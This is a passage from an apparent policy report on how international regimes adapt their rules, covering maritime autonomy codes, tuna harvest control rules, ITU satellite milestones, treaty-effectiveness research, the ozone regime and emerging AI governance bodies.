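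Opt-outs make fast procedures easier to accept. A government that objects to a SOLAS amendment in time is not bound by it, and any government can delay applying one for a year. The World Health Organization's health regulations work similarly. Changes that its members adopted in June 2024, after the pandemic, took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025, calling them a threat to its sovereignty. An opt-out does little damage if a small country uses it, but a rule may be of little use if it exempts the main producer or user of a technology.

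Parliaments lose some control too. The US Senate had to approve the Kigali Amendment and did so only in September 2022, almost six years after governments adopted it. It never had to approve the adjustments on CFCs. Congress had provided for those in advance in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out whenever the protocol's became faster. That seems a good model for other countries, because legislators debated the delegation once, in public, and could still repeal it. Without such a law, officials may agree to an international rule that they have no power to enforce at home.

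### Starting with a voluntary code

A body that knows too little to write a binding rule can publish a voluntary one and watch how it works. IMO is doing this with ships that sail by remote control or by themselves. In May 2026, after nearly a decade of talks and trials, it adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. The code covers navigation, fire safety, cybersecurity and the centres on land from which people control such ships. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when not on board (IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026)).

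DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* attributes the Code's voluntary status to the variety of possible designs and the need to let safety rules mature through experience. DNV certifies ships and will probably earn money from approving ships covered by the Code, but the reasoning is sound. A crewless barge on a short fixed route has little in common with a container ship whose crew hands over control at night.

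IMO has set dates for each step. Its safety committee was due in December 2026 to start work on an "experience-building phase", in which governments will submit data on how the code works in practice, according to the US Coast Guard. IMO plans to start drafting a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. These dates may slip, since an earlier plan had the mandatory code in force by 2028. But setting dates is an improvement on how IMO handled its code for dangerous cargoes, which began as a recommendation in 1965 and became mandatory only in 2004.

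The experience that IMO collects may be misleading, because companies that follow a voluntary code are likely to be more careful than those that ignore it, and nobody has to report a near miss under the code. Outsiders also had trouble judging the code at first because the final text was still not public two weeks before it took effect (Friedman, 2026, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*).

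Ships built during the voluntary period may also be exempt from part of the binding code. Under the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1974), a change to the rules on a ship's structure applies only to ships whose construction begins after the change takes effect, unless the parties expressly decide otherwise. Cargo ships often sail for 25 years or more, so an autonomous ship begun in 2031 could still be under the older structural rules in the 2050s unless the mandatory code requires a refit.

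## Agreeing in advance how the rules will respond to data

Even a fast procedure like tacit acceptance begins with governments agreeing that a rule should change. They can avoid much of that bargaining by agreeing once, in advance, on a trigger, which is a measured value at which a specified response follows. Fisheries bodies have the most experience with such rules, because estimates of fish stocks change every few years and ministers are reluctant to tell fleets to catch less.

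### Turning an estimate into a catch limit

A harvest control rule is a formula that converts the estimated size of a fish stock into a catch limit. Suppose governments agree to catch 20% of a stock each year while it is above 500,000 tonnes. Below that level the percentage falls in a straight line, reaching zero at 200,000 tonnes. Between the two levels, the formula is:

catch rate = 20% × (stock − 200,000) ÷ 300,000

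| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Catch rate | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 20% | 120,000 |
| 350,000 | 10% | 35,000 |
| 150,000 | 0% | 0 |

A stock of 350,000 tonnes is 42% smaller than one of 600,000 tonnes, but its catch limit is 71% lower. Because the limit falls by a larger percentage than the stock does, a depleted stock has a better chance to recover.

The slope also magnifies mistakes. If scientists overestimate a stock of 350,000 tonnes by 10%, putting it at 385,000, the catch limit rises from 35,000 tonnes to about 47,500, which is 36% too high. Estimates of fish stocks are often wrong by more than 10%, so a rule that looks cautious may still lead to overfishing.

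### Testing rules on simulated fish

Scientists can find out how a rule copes with such errors before anyone adopts it. Their method, management strategy evaluation, has four steps:

1. They build many versions of a computer model of the fishery. The versions differ in whatever is uncertain, such as how fast the fish breed or how many fish boats catch illegally, but all fit the past data reasonably well.
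2. For each simulated year, the program generates the data that scientists would have collected, including realistic errors. It calculates the catch limit from those data alone, without using the true size of the simulated stock.
3. The program removes the catch, lets the remaining fish grow and breed, and repeats the process for several decades.
4. The scientists compare rules across thousands of runs. They look at how often the stock recovers, how much the fleet catches and how sharply the limit jumps.

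The scientists who designed the whaling procedure worked in much the same way. The method suits deep uncertainty because scientists need to agree only on which versions of the model are worth testing, not on which one is right. But governments still have to decide how much risk to accept in return for larger catches, and a rule can fail under conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

### Southern bluefin tuna

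Southern bluefin tuna mature slowly and sell for high prices as sashimi. In the late 1990s the countries fishing for them could not agree on a total catch, and in 1999 Australia and New Zealand took Japan to an international tribunal for catching extra fish in the name of research. Their joint body, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), used simulations from 2002 to 2011 to test possible rules for setting the catch, according to its *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*. It adopted one in 2011 and used it to set limits for 2012 to 2020.

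A replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, has guided the limits since 2021. A fisheries body calls the whole package of data, calculations and harvest control rule a management procedure. This one uses three kinds of data:

- how many fish Japanese longline boats, which trail thousands of baited hooks, catch for a given amount of fishing
- gene tagging, in which scientists take tissue from two-year-old fish, release them and look for the same DNA in the next year's catch
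- close-kin analysis, in which scientists look for parents, offspring and half-siblings among the fish they sample, since close relatives turn up less often when there are more adults

Gene tagging estimates the number of fish by simple proportion. If scientists tag 5,000 young fish, test 10,000 a year later and find 25 matches, there were about 2 million (5,000 × 10,000 ÷ 25). The chance error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of matches, or about 20% with 25 matches and 33% with nine.

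The Cape Town Procedure sets the limit for three years at a time. Any change must be at least 100 tonnes and no more than 3,000 tonnes, a maximum that protects crews and processors from sudden swings. The scientists adjusted the formula until the simulated stock had a 50% chance of reaching 30% of its original level by 2035.

| Years | Total catch limit (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 17,647 |
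| 2021–2023 | 17,647 |
| 2024–2026 | 20,647 |
| 2027–2029 | 23,647 |

The spawning stock grew from about 5% of its original level in 2010 to about 20% in 2020. The 2026 assessment estimates the stock's capacity to reproduce at 28% of its original level, and the weight of fish aged ten and over at 23%. CCSBT expects reproductive capacity to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. The procedure was not the only cause of the recovery, because members had cut catches shortly before adopting it, and the number of young fish has also recovered from very low levels in the early 2000s. Still, few overfished stocks have recovered this well while their catch limits were rising.

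Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) quotes Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for such procedures, calling this one "the gold standard" for tuna. The article also reports that members accept the total but argue over how to divide it, which the procedure does not decide. In 2025 Indonesia tried and failed to get a larger share. Its limit was 1,336 tonnes, about 6% of the total, and it was also giving up 91.3 tonnes a year to make up for an earlier overcatch (CCSBT). A year later, the members settled the shares for 2027–2029.

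Other tuna bodies have adopted similar methods. The Atlantic commission now has a procedure for skipjack (SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC*). Talks on Pacific bluefin deadlocked in July 2026, but a month later the two commissions responsible agreed on a method for setting limits in the east and west for 2027 and 2028 (AgNavigator's *Tuna talks progress* (2026)). The method raises the total limit by about 18%, which makes it easier to share.

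An agreed total achieves little if countries do not keep to their shares. For years, governments around the north-east Atlantic have accepted a scientific limit for mackerel while setting national quotas that add up to far more. In 2025 their scientific advisers called for a 70% cut.

### When the data are missing or doubtful

A formula needs data every time someone runs it, but surveys are sometimes cancelled. The tuna procedure therefore has "meta-rules" under which scientists check every year for exceptional circumstances, meaning events or readings outside the range the simulations covered. If they find any, they judge how serious these are and whether to change the recommended limit. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, by three Australian government scientists (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025), shows how this works.

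Poor fishing and the pandemic stopped the tagging work in 2020, so that year has no figure. The gap counted as exceptional but not serious, because the designers had made sure the procedure could run with missing data. Scientists could also adjust for three seasons in which too few tissue samples came from Indonesia.

They were more worried about money. In 2024 the members cut funding for gene tagging, and later they changed the programme in ways that alter how the formula uses its data. The simulations had not covered those changes, and Preece and colleagues recommend designing and testing a new procedure if the changes continue. The members plan to review the current procedure in 2027 and have asked for options that balance the cost of data against its usefulness. The governments that pay for this monitoring also want larger quotas, so a small charge on each tonne landed might be a safer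 source of funds than their yearly budgets.

The Japanese catch rate is a harder problem, because the data exist but may be misleading. The index for 2024 was higher than in any year since 1969 and at the edge of the range the simulations had predicted. The Japanese fleet has been fishing in fewer and fewer areas, so a statistical model has to estimate catch rates in the others, and its recent estimates have been high. Crews may also be keeping small fish they once released, because their quotas have grown. If so, a larger quota raises the measured catch rate, which helps to justify a still larger quota.

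This index was the main reason for the 3,000-tonne increase for 2027–2029, the most that the procedure allows. In 2026 the scientific committee declared the 2025 reading exceptional too, but kept its advice because the trend was positive and it judged the risk to the stock to be low (CCSBT). That argument is partly circular, since the doubtful readings are part of the trend. The decision still looks reasonable, because the committee estimated that the stock could sustain a catch of up to 32,529 tonnes, or 26,400 at the low end, and the new limit is below both. The cap on increases also kept a possibly false reading from raising the limit further. The same decision would have been reckless if the stock had been at 5% of its original level.

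The members could have rejected the advice. Under their resolution, the procedure "shall be used to guide" the total catch (CCSBT, 2025), so they still have to adopt each limit themselves.

### Deadlines for satellite constellations

Satellite regulators had a problem with spectrum warehousing, where companies claim more radio frequencies than they use. A government registers a planned satellite system with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) on a company's behalf, and companies that register later generally have to work around earlier ones to avoid interference. A company could once secure frequencies for a constellation of thousands of satellites by launching just one, and could then block rivals or sell its position.

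In November 2019 the ITU's members adopted deployment milestones for large satellite constellations in certain frequency bands (ITU, 2019). A company has seven years from registration to start using its frequencies. After that period, it must have 10% of its satellites in orbit within two years, 50% within five and all within seven, according to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*. For older systems, the milestone deadlines are counted from 1 January 2021.

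If a company misses a deadline, its registered constellation shrinks to at most ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit at the first deadline, twice the number at the second, or the actual number at the third. A company that registered 1,000 satellites and has 60 in orbit at the first deadline can keep 600. If it has only 200 in orbit at the second, it can keep 400.

By 15 April 2025, twelve registrations had a recorded result for the 10% deadline. Seven had met it and five had missed it, including two with a waiver. The table lists six of the twelve, from the ITU database.

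| Registration | Government | Satellites registered | Declared in orbit | 10% deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM-1 (Starlink) | Norway | 4,408 | 442 | Met |
| L5 (OneWeb) | United Kingdom | 2,692 | 279 | Met |
| STEAM-2 (Starlink) | Norway | 1,312 | 133 | Met |
| MCSAT LEO | France | 774 | 77 | Met |
| 3ECOM-1 | Liechtenstein | 288 | 1 | Missed, with a waiver |
| COMMSTELLATION | Canada | 118 | 1 | Missed |

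The operators that met the deadline declared almost exactly 10%. Starlink already had thousands of satellites in orbit by then, so these counts probably reflect what each operator chose to declare for one registration. The database also includes a French registration that covered 5,538 satellites but had only one in orbit, which illustrates why members wanted the rule.

The deadlines can be waived, as the case of Liechtenstein's 3ECOM-1 shows. The Radio Regulations Board, a group of elected experts that rules on hard cases, first refused a one-year extension for the country's registrations (de Selding, *ITU Board rejects Liechtenstein deadline-waiver request for 2 LEO constellations*). In July 2023 it waived the 10% requirement for Rivada, the American company that then planned to use them. Rivada had financing from its parent company and was due to launch 144 satellites by June 2026 (Via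 Satellite, *ITU Waives Rivada Constellation Deadline*, 2023).

Rivada and Liechtenstein then fell out, and the frequencies went to a European company, Open Cosmos. It launched two satellites in January 2026, according to Advanced Television's *Open Cosmos asks ITU for launch variation*. It had been negotiating to launch 24 more in May, but the type of rocket it planned to use failed on 12 January. The 50% deadline passed on 10 June. Two days later, Open Cosmos signed a contract with another launch company, and Liechtenstein asked for an extension to June 2027.

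The Board grants extensions for *force majeure*, an event the operator could not have foreseen, avoided or controlled. ITU's *Resumen de decisiones de la 102ª reunión* (2026) records that the Board thought the rocket failure might qualify. But it wanted proof that the satellites would otherwise have been ready and an explanation of why the plan had changed since 2023. It suspended the deadline until its next meeting. At the same July meeting, it refused Australia more time to bring a different kind of satellite into use because the operator had knowingly chosen a risky new design.

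In the autumn, the Board granted Open Cosmos the extension but halved its constellation, Space Intel Report reported on 3 November. This seems fair for a company that had built satellites, but far fewer than Rivada had promised. But a project that missed the 10% deadline has now had a second reprieve, and other governments have probably noticed. Canada has asked for an additional extension of the 10% deadline for one of its registrations (ITU).

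### Planning without a forecast

Management strategy evaluation works much like RAND's approach of testing a plan against many futures. In the main version of that approach, robust decision making, analysts use an algorithm to find what the plan's failures have in common. For example, a city's water plan might fail mainly when rainfall drops by a tenth and demand rises by a fifth. Officials can then discuss how much to spend guarding against that combination.

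Analysts often compare plans by their regret, the gap between a plan's cost in a given future and the cost of the best plan for that future. The table gives invented costs, in millions of dollars and including flood damage, for a town choosing a sea wall.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if it rises fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 40 |
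| Low wall on foundations that can carry a higher one | 20 | 60 | 10 |

The adaptable wall costs more than the cheapest option in both futures, but never by more than $10 million. Lempert argues that predictions can undermine trust when the future is this uncertain, and the council can choose this wall without making one. But if the town were more than 80% sure of a slow rise, the plain low wall would cost less on average. The ranking also depends on which futures the analysts include.

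The adaptable wall saves money only if someone raises it in time. In a method called adaptive pathways, planners map out which measures could follow one another and when each will stop being enough. They choose signposts, the measurements they will watch, and set a trigger for each early enough to prepare the next step:

trigger = level at which the measure fails − (rate of change × time needed to act)

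Suppose the low wall protects the town until the sea has risen 100 centimetres, and raising the wall takes 20 years. If the sea is rising 1 centimetre a year, work must start when it has risen 80 centimetres, but at 2 centimetres a year, work must start at 60. The town therefore has to track how fast the sea is rising as well as its level, and revise the trigger when the speed changes.

England's Environment Agency has managed flood defences on the Thames estuary this way since 2012. After its first ten-year review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency can do this largely on its own authority, whereas an international body would usually need its members to agree.

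### Where triggers fail

Triggers, like monitoring, depend on a measurable quantity that stands for the harm. Such a quantity is hard to find for biological weapons or AI capability, and even one that is easy to count can mislead. The number of satellites in orbit doesn't measure interference or debris, and launch deadlines give companies a reason to launch before they are ready.

Companies and governments may also change the number a rule relies on without addressing the problem it is meant to measure. An operator with no customers can launch cheap satellites just to keep its registration. Fishing crews can raise their catch rate by working only the best waters. The tuna procedure is partly protected because it also uses genetic data, and a fleet cannot easily change how many parent-offspring pairs turn up in the samples. Members can still weaken that protection by paying for fewer samples.

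Even an honest measurement may come too late. The tuna limit for 2029 is based on data that end in 2024, which is tolerable for a fish that lives for decades, especially with a yearly check. A satellite company has fourteen years from registration to put its whole constellation in orbit, and the industry can change completely in that time. If harm could arrive without any gradual change beforehand, a trigger gives no useful warning, and governments have to decide in advance without relying on a trigger.

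Pressure to renegotiate tends to be strongest just before a trigger takes effect. The US communications regulator required Amazon to launch half of its 3,232 broadband satellites by 30 July 2026 or lose permission to launch the rest. In June, when Amazon was clearly going to miss the deadline, the regulator waived the requirement (Ars Technica, *FCC lifts looming deadline for Amazon Leo satellite broadband constellation*, 2026). Enforcing it would have crippled a Starlink competitor over what might have been a short delay.

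A milder penalty is easier to enforce. The ITU's rule shrinks a constellation in proportion to the shortfall, and a harvest control rule lowers the catch gradually before closing a fishery, so those affected have less to gain from demanding an exemption. Some exemptions will still be fair, such as after a rocket failure. The drafters should say in advance what qualifies, who decides and what the applicant gives up in return. The response should go ahead unless the body that decides on exemptions stops it.

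## Judging whether a mechanism worked, and why

Nobody can say exactly how much of the southern bluefin tuna's recovery came from the formula that set the catch. Most claims that an international mechanism "worked" have this weakness, and it helps to split them into four questions:

1. Did the mechanism produce a finding?
2. Did governments change a rule in response?
3. Did states or companies change what they were doing?
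4. Is the problem smaller than it would have been otherwise?

A mechanism can do well on the early questions and fail on the later ones. The whaling scientists finished their method for setting catch limits, but the International Whaling Commission never used it. The global stocktake produced a finding and perhaps some stronger targets, but a country can set a target and miss it. Researchers can usually answer the first two questions from meeting records, and the third from data on production, catches or weapons. The fourth requires an estimate of what would have happened without the mechanism (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe.

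### Easy promises

Comparing countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not can misstate the treaty's effect, because governments choose which treaties to join and often choose ones that require little beyond what they already planned to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point in 1996 in response to scholars who were impressed by how well states comply with treaties. They argued that a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaty is undemanding.

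Members of the International Monetary Fund can formally promise not to restrict payments for foreign goods and services. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had made this promise were much less likely to impose restrictions. When Jana von Stein re-examined the evidence in 2005 and accounted for the conditions that led governments to sign, much of the difference disappeared. The Fund's staff had encouraged governments to sign when they seemed ready to comply.

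Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a score that makes the counterfactual explicit:

effectiveness = (level without the treaty − actual level) ÷ (level without the treaty − best achievable level)

Suppose the countries around a lake discharge 70 tonnes of a pollutant a year and could reasonably get down to 40. Their treaty scores 50% (30 ÷ 60) if they would have discharged 100 tonnes without it, but only 25% (10 ÷ 40) if they would have discharged 80. The actual pollution is the same in both cases, so the score depends heavily on the estimate of what the countries would have discharged without the treaty.

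Helm and Sprinz applied their score to Europe's agreements on acid rain, using experts' estimates of what would have happened without them, and found that the agreements had helped but fell well short of the best outcome. In 2011 Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta used emissions statistics instead and found no significant effect from the two sulphur agreements. Experts may credit a treaty with cuts that would have happened anyway, for example because power stations were switching from coal to gas. Statistical comparisons can miss effects that begin before a treaty is signed or spread to countries outside it. The true effect may well lie between the two findings.

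### What treaties achieve on average

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest comparison of treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's account in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). Trade and finance treaties tended to achieve their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit on average.

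The team also compared four features of the treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. This raises doubts about most of the mechanisms described so far, because assessment panels, monitoring and review conferences mainly provide oversight and transparency.

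But too few of the treaties had enforcement mechanisms to show that enforcement was the cause. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that two of the five environmental treaties in the study had them, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did.

The averages are also hard to interpret because they reflect how confident researchers can be that an effect exists more than how large it is. To combine results on subjects as different as torture and trade, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5%, would score 4, while one that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 10%, would score only 2.

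Studies also found larger effects when they measured change from the date of signing than from ratification, and no effect when they measured it from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal duty does. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, and companies may start adapting as soon as a rule looks certain. If so, shortening the wait between adoption and legal effect may matter less than helping governments agree sooner.

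The same study found weaker effects for treaties negotiated in larger forums, possibly because getting more countries to agree weakens the text. Even the favourable result for trade is disputed. Andrew Rose found in 2004 that members of the world trading system traded little more with each other than with outsiders, but other economists using different methods have since found large effects.

### What governments write into treaties

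Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied the contents of treaties. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book, describes a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) adds figures on how governments can get out of these agreements.

| Feature | Share of agreements |
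|---|---|
| Some form of flexibility | 96% |
| A right to withdraw | 70% |
| An escape clause, which lets a party suspend its duties in special circumstances | 19% |
| A fixed end date | Over 80% of economic agreements, just over half of environmental ones |
| Monitoring | Just over half |
| A procedure for settling disputes | About half |

An end date works as a compulsory review, because the parties have to decide whether to renew the agreement. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that governments use end dates more when they are less certain how an agreement will turn out. End dates may also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. That may be partly because governments make their most important agreements permanent, but it also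 makes sense to argue less over a rule that will expire.

A treaty that is too easy to leave can deter governments from joining, because their partners may leave too. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign an environmental treaty if it requires relatively long notice of withdrawal.

Koremenos's sample shows what governments were willing to accept, not what worked. Because it includes only agreements that took effect, it cannot show which clauses caused other negotiations to fail.

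### The argument over punishment

Koremenos argues that governments choose treaty clauses to suit the problem. Countries that have agreed on a technical standard have little reason to break it, so a penalty would serve no purpose. When each country gains by cheating while the others comply, Koremenos expects countries to cheat unless the treaty provides for punishment or a way to settle disputes.

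If this is right, simple comparisons of treaties with and without enforcement are misleading. Governments may add penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would make enforcement look less useful than it is. Or they may accept penalties only where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. Comparisons of monitoring have the same problem, so Hoffman's finding that oversight had no measurable benefit does not show that inspectors are useless.

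In the experience of Abram and Antonia Chayes, most governments that break a treaty do so because its wording is unclear or they lack money or skilled staff. They called the effort to write sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time", according to *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006). Downs and his co-authors replied that this is true only of shallow treaties, which require little change from governments, and that deeper ones need stronger enforcement.

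Specialists in environmental regimes have mostly avoided naming one feature that decides whether a regime works. In 2011 Helmut Breitmeier, Arild Underdal and Oran Young compared two databases of experts' scores for regimes and found that regimes often made a difference. The results varied with the balance of power, the roles of leading and reluctant states, the decision rules, the depth of the commitments and how well people understood the problem. In a review the same year, Young concluded that combinations of factors usually matter more than any single factor.

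These studies examine many more environmental regimes, and in more depth, than Hoffman's study of five treaties. But the experts who scored the regimes knew how each had turned out, and some had spent years studying a single one, which may have made them generous. Hoffman's method is stricter but can only include effects that someone has measured.

The ozone regime has used both help and penalties. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, other governments helped pay to close its factories, and the parties restricted its exports in the meantime. The parties did not suspend any country's trading rights until 2025. Help probably works best when a government wants to comply, but a credible penalty probably works better when it does not.

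### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Scientists estimate what this achieved by modelling a "world avoided", in which production had kept growing. Paul Newman and colleagues assumed growth of 3% a year and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. Using similar assumptions, Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by 2100. The chemicals themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases, would have caused about 1.7°C of that warming, and the rest would have come from plants absorbing less carbon dioxide because of damage from ultraviolet light.

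These models measure the value of stopping the chemicals, which is larger than the effect of the treaty. They assume that nobody would have restricted CFCs even as the ozone layer collapsed. But the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFC spray cans by about 1980. Later in the 1980s, an American government analysis estimated that acting alone would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts were roughly what countries would have made out of self-interest.

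In 1996, Harry Slaper and colleagues made a more useful comparison by estimating skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe under different versions of the rules.

| Rules | Effect on skin cancer |
|---|---|
| No limits | Up to four times as common by 2100 |
| The 1987 protocol, never changed | Up to twice as common by 2100 |
| The protocol as revised by 1992 | Almost 10% more common at its peak, around 2060 |

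The original protocol would have slowed the damage without stopping it, and only the revisions made recovery possible. This is probably the best evidence that a regime's ability to change its rules matters. It does not show that the assessment panels and voting rules caused the revisions, because several other conditions were unusually favorable to them.

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could negotiate with them and count what they produced. Far more companies used CFCs, so the small number of producers helps explain how the treaty came about better than how thousands of factories changed their methods.

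The Montreal Protocol seems to have created much of the supply of CFC substitutes that later made it cheap to comply. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when it expected no regulation. The economist Eugenie Dugoua compared patents and scientific papers on CFC substitutes with those on similar chemicals, and found that work on the substitutes rose sharply after the treaty was signed in 1987. This is evidence against the many accounts that treat the treaty as easy because substitutes were ready.

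**Visible harm.** British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but the negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol largely set it aside because nobody had yet proved the cause. The proof came within months, and in March 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. The hole therefore explains the much stricter rules of 1990 better than it explains the original protocol. Skin cancer was also a vivid danger for voters in the countries that produced most of the chemicals.

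**Trade measures.** From 1990 parties could not import the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to them. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer trading partners. The economist Scott Barrett considers the threat of these bans central to the treaty's success. His claim is hard to test because almost every country joined and the parties rarely had to carry out the threat. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the parties extended the ban to methyl bromide in 1997. A similar ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the Kigali Amendment starts in 2033. As of July 2026, 25 parties to the treaty had not ratified the amendment.

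The parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund in 1990. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had made clear that they wanted money and technology first. Without them, growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals in Asia could have cancelled much of the cut elsewhere. The protocol's trade measures probably worked better alongside the fund, because a poor country could avoid trade restrictions without paying the whole cost of complying.

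The review process then let governments take advantage of these conditions. The panels could report that a substitute worked, and the parties could bring a deadline forward without waiting for ratification. The same panels and procedures would probably have achieved much less if CFCs had been as hard to replace as coal and oil. But if the 1987 rules had been fixed, using new substitutes to make faster cuts would have depended on each government's willingness to go further alone.

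### Strains in 2026

The fund's $695 million for 2027–2029 is about 30% less than the record sum of just under $1 billion three years earlier, and only $360 million of it is new money. The fund still had unspent money, which gave donors a reason to give less. Australia and the United States also argued in July that the last replenishment had far exceeded what developing countries needed, while China, Indonesia and others said their needs were growing. The clearest test of whether the parties gave too little will be whether countries meet the 1 January 2030 deadline for ending HCFCs.

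The parties also came close to their first vote, over a seat on the ten-member committee that handles breaches of the protocol. In November 2025 they could not agree on a nominee from the Eastern European group. Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan both wanted the seat, and the Central Asian countries, which belong to the same group, wanted a larger role in it. The committee could not meet while the seat was empty, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). Megumi Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, warned that a vote would be the first time in the protocol's 40-year history that the parties had failed to reach consensus (UNEP's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026)).

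The parties called an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok on 14 July 2026 to settle the matter. Uzbekistan withdrew, Armenia reported that the group had agreed on Azerbaijan, and the parties elected the new members by acclamation. The meeting lasted 50 minutes, according to UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

It is worrying that a quarrel about regional groups could keep the compliance committee from meeting for half a year. A vote on one committee seat would have done little harm. A rule that the committee may work with nine members, or that the previous member stays on until the parties choose a successor, would prevent such a delay. In November the parties also failed, for the second year in a row, to agree on ways to improve licensing and fight illegal trade, even though some of the tools under discussion were voluntary.

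### Conditions a designer can create

*Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Greenspon, 2020) compares eleven earlier arrangements, including the Outer Space Treaty and the World Trade Organization. It identifies four features of a problem that shape what is possible: how much private groups are involved, how hard it is to enter the activity, how much the activity matters to national security, and how easily people can escape the rules by going elsewhere. Anyone designing an arrangement has to take most of these features as given.

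The table scores the main cases from the earlier sections on six conditions that the ozone case and the comparative studies suggest are important. "Outsiders lose" means that a country or company loses something by staying outside the rules. For example, the chemical weapons treaty restricts trade with non-members, and ports can detain unsafe ships whatever flag they fly.

| Case | Few have to change | Bearable cost | Good measurements | Outsiders lose | Help with costs | No single veto on rule changes | Result so far |
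|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ozone layer recovering |
| Climate | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Slightly stronger targets, still too weak |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Declared stockpiles destroyed, occasional attacks |
| Biological weapons | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Huge Soviet programme stayed hidden |
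| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Few new nuclear states, large arsenals remain |
| Central Arctic fishing | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Not needed | No | No fishing, but no real test yet |
| Southern bluefin tuna | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Stock recovering |
| Ship safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Regular updates to the rules |
| Satellite constellations | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Oversized claims shrink, with some waivers |

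These scores are rough judgements, and knowing the results makes it easy to find conditions that fit them. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of six conditions that tend to occur together. The most informative comparison is between the chemical and biological weapons treaties, because both ban weapons that most armies had little use for. The chemical treaty has inspectors, trade restrictions and a way to act despite a single member's objection, and the biological treaty has none of these. Part of the difference in their results comes from the weapons themselves, though, since a stockpile of nerve gas is easier to find than a freezer of bacteria.

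Negotiators can write the last three conditions into a treaty, but each depends partly on what the members already have. A trade ban hurts outsiders only if the members control a large share of the market. A fund needs rich members that expect to gain more than they pay. Governments will give up a veto only if they trust the others not to misuse the power to outvote them. A treaty cannot reduce the number of producers or make a weapon less valuable to an army, so those conditions mostly have to exist beforehand.

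Cost and measurement lie in between, because both can improve with money and time. The ozone treaty encouraged companies to develop substitutes, and scientists had been measuring CFCs in the air since the early 1970s, before any government agreed to limit them. Neither kind of work needs every country's consent, so governments that lack the other conditions can pay for research on alternatives and build instruments now, even if a treaty is years away.

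## How well the existing AI bodies keep pace

No worldwide treaty on AI is in force, but since 2023 governments have set up several bodies that do parts of the six-step cycle. Two groups of experts assess the science, and a yearly UN forum discusses it. The European Union regulates companies that offer AI models in its market, and the United States and China have agreed to talk. Most of this work is assessment. AI already has a standing scientific panel, while parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to create one since 2022.

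### A panel that governments cannot edit

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Panel must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its remit excludes military AI.

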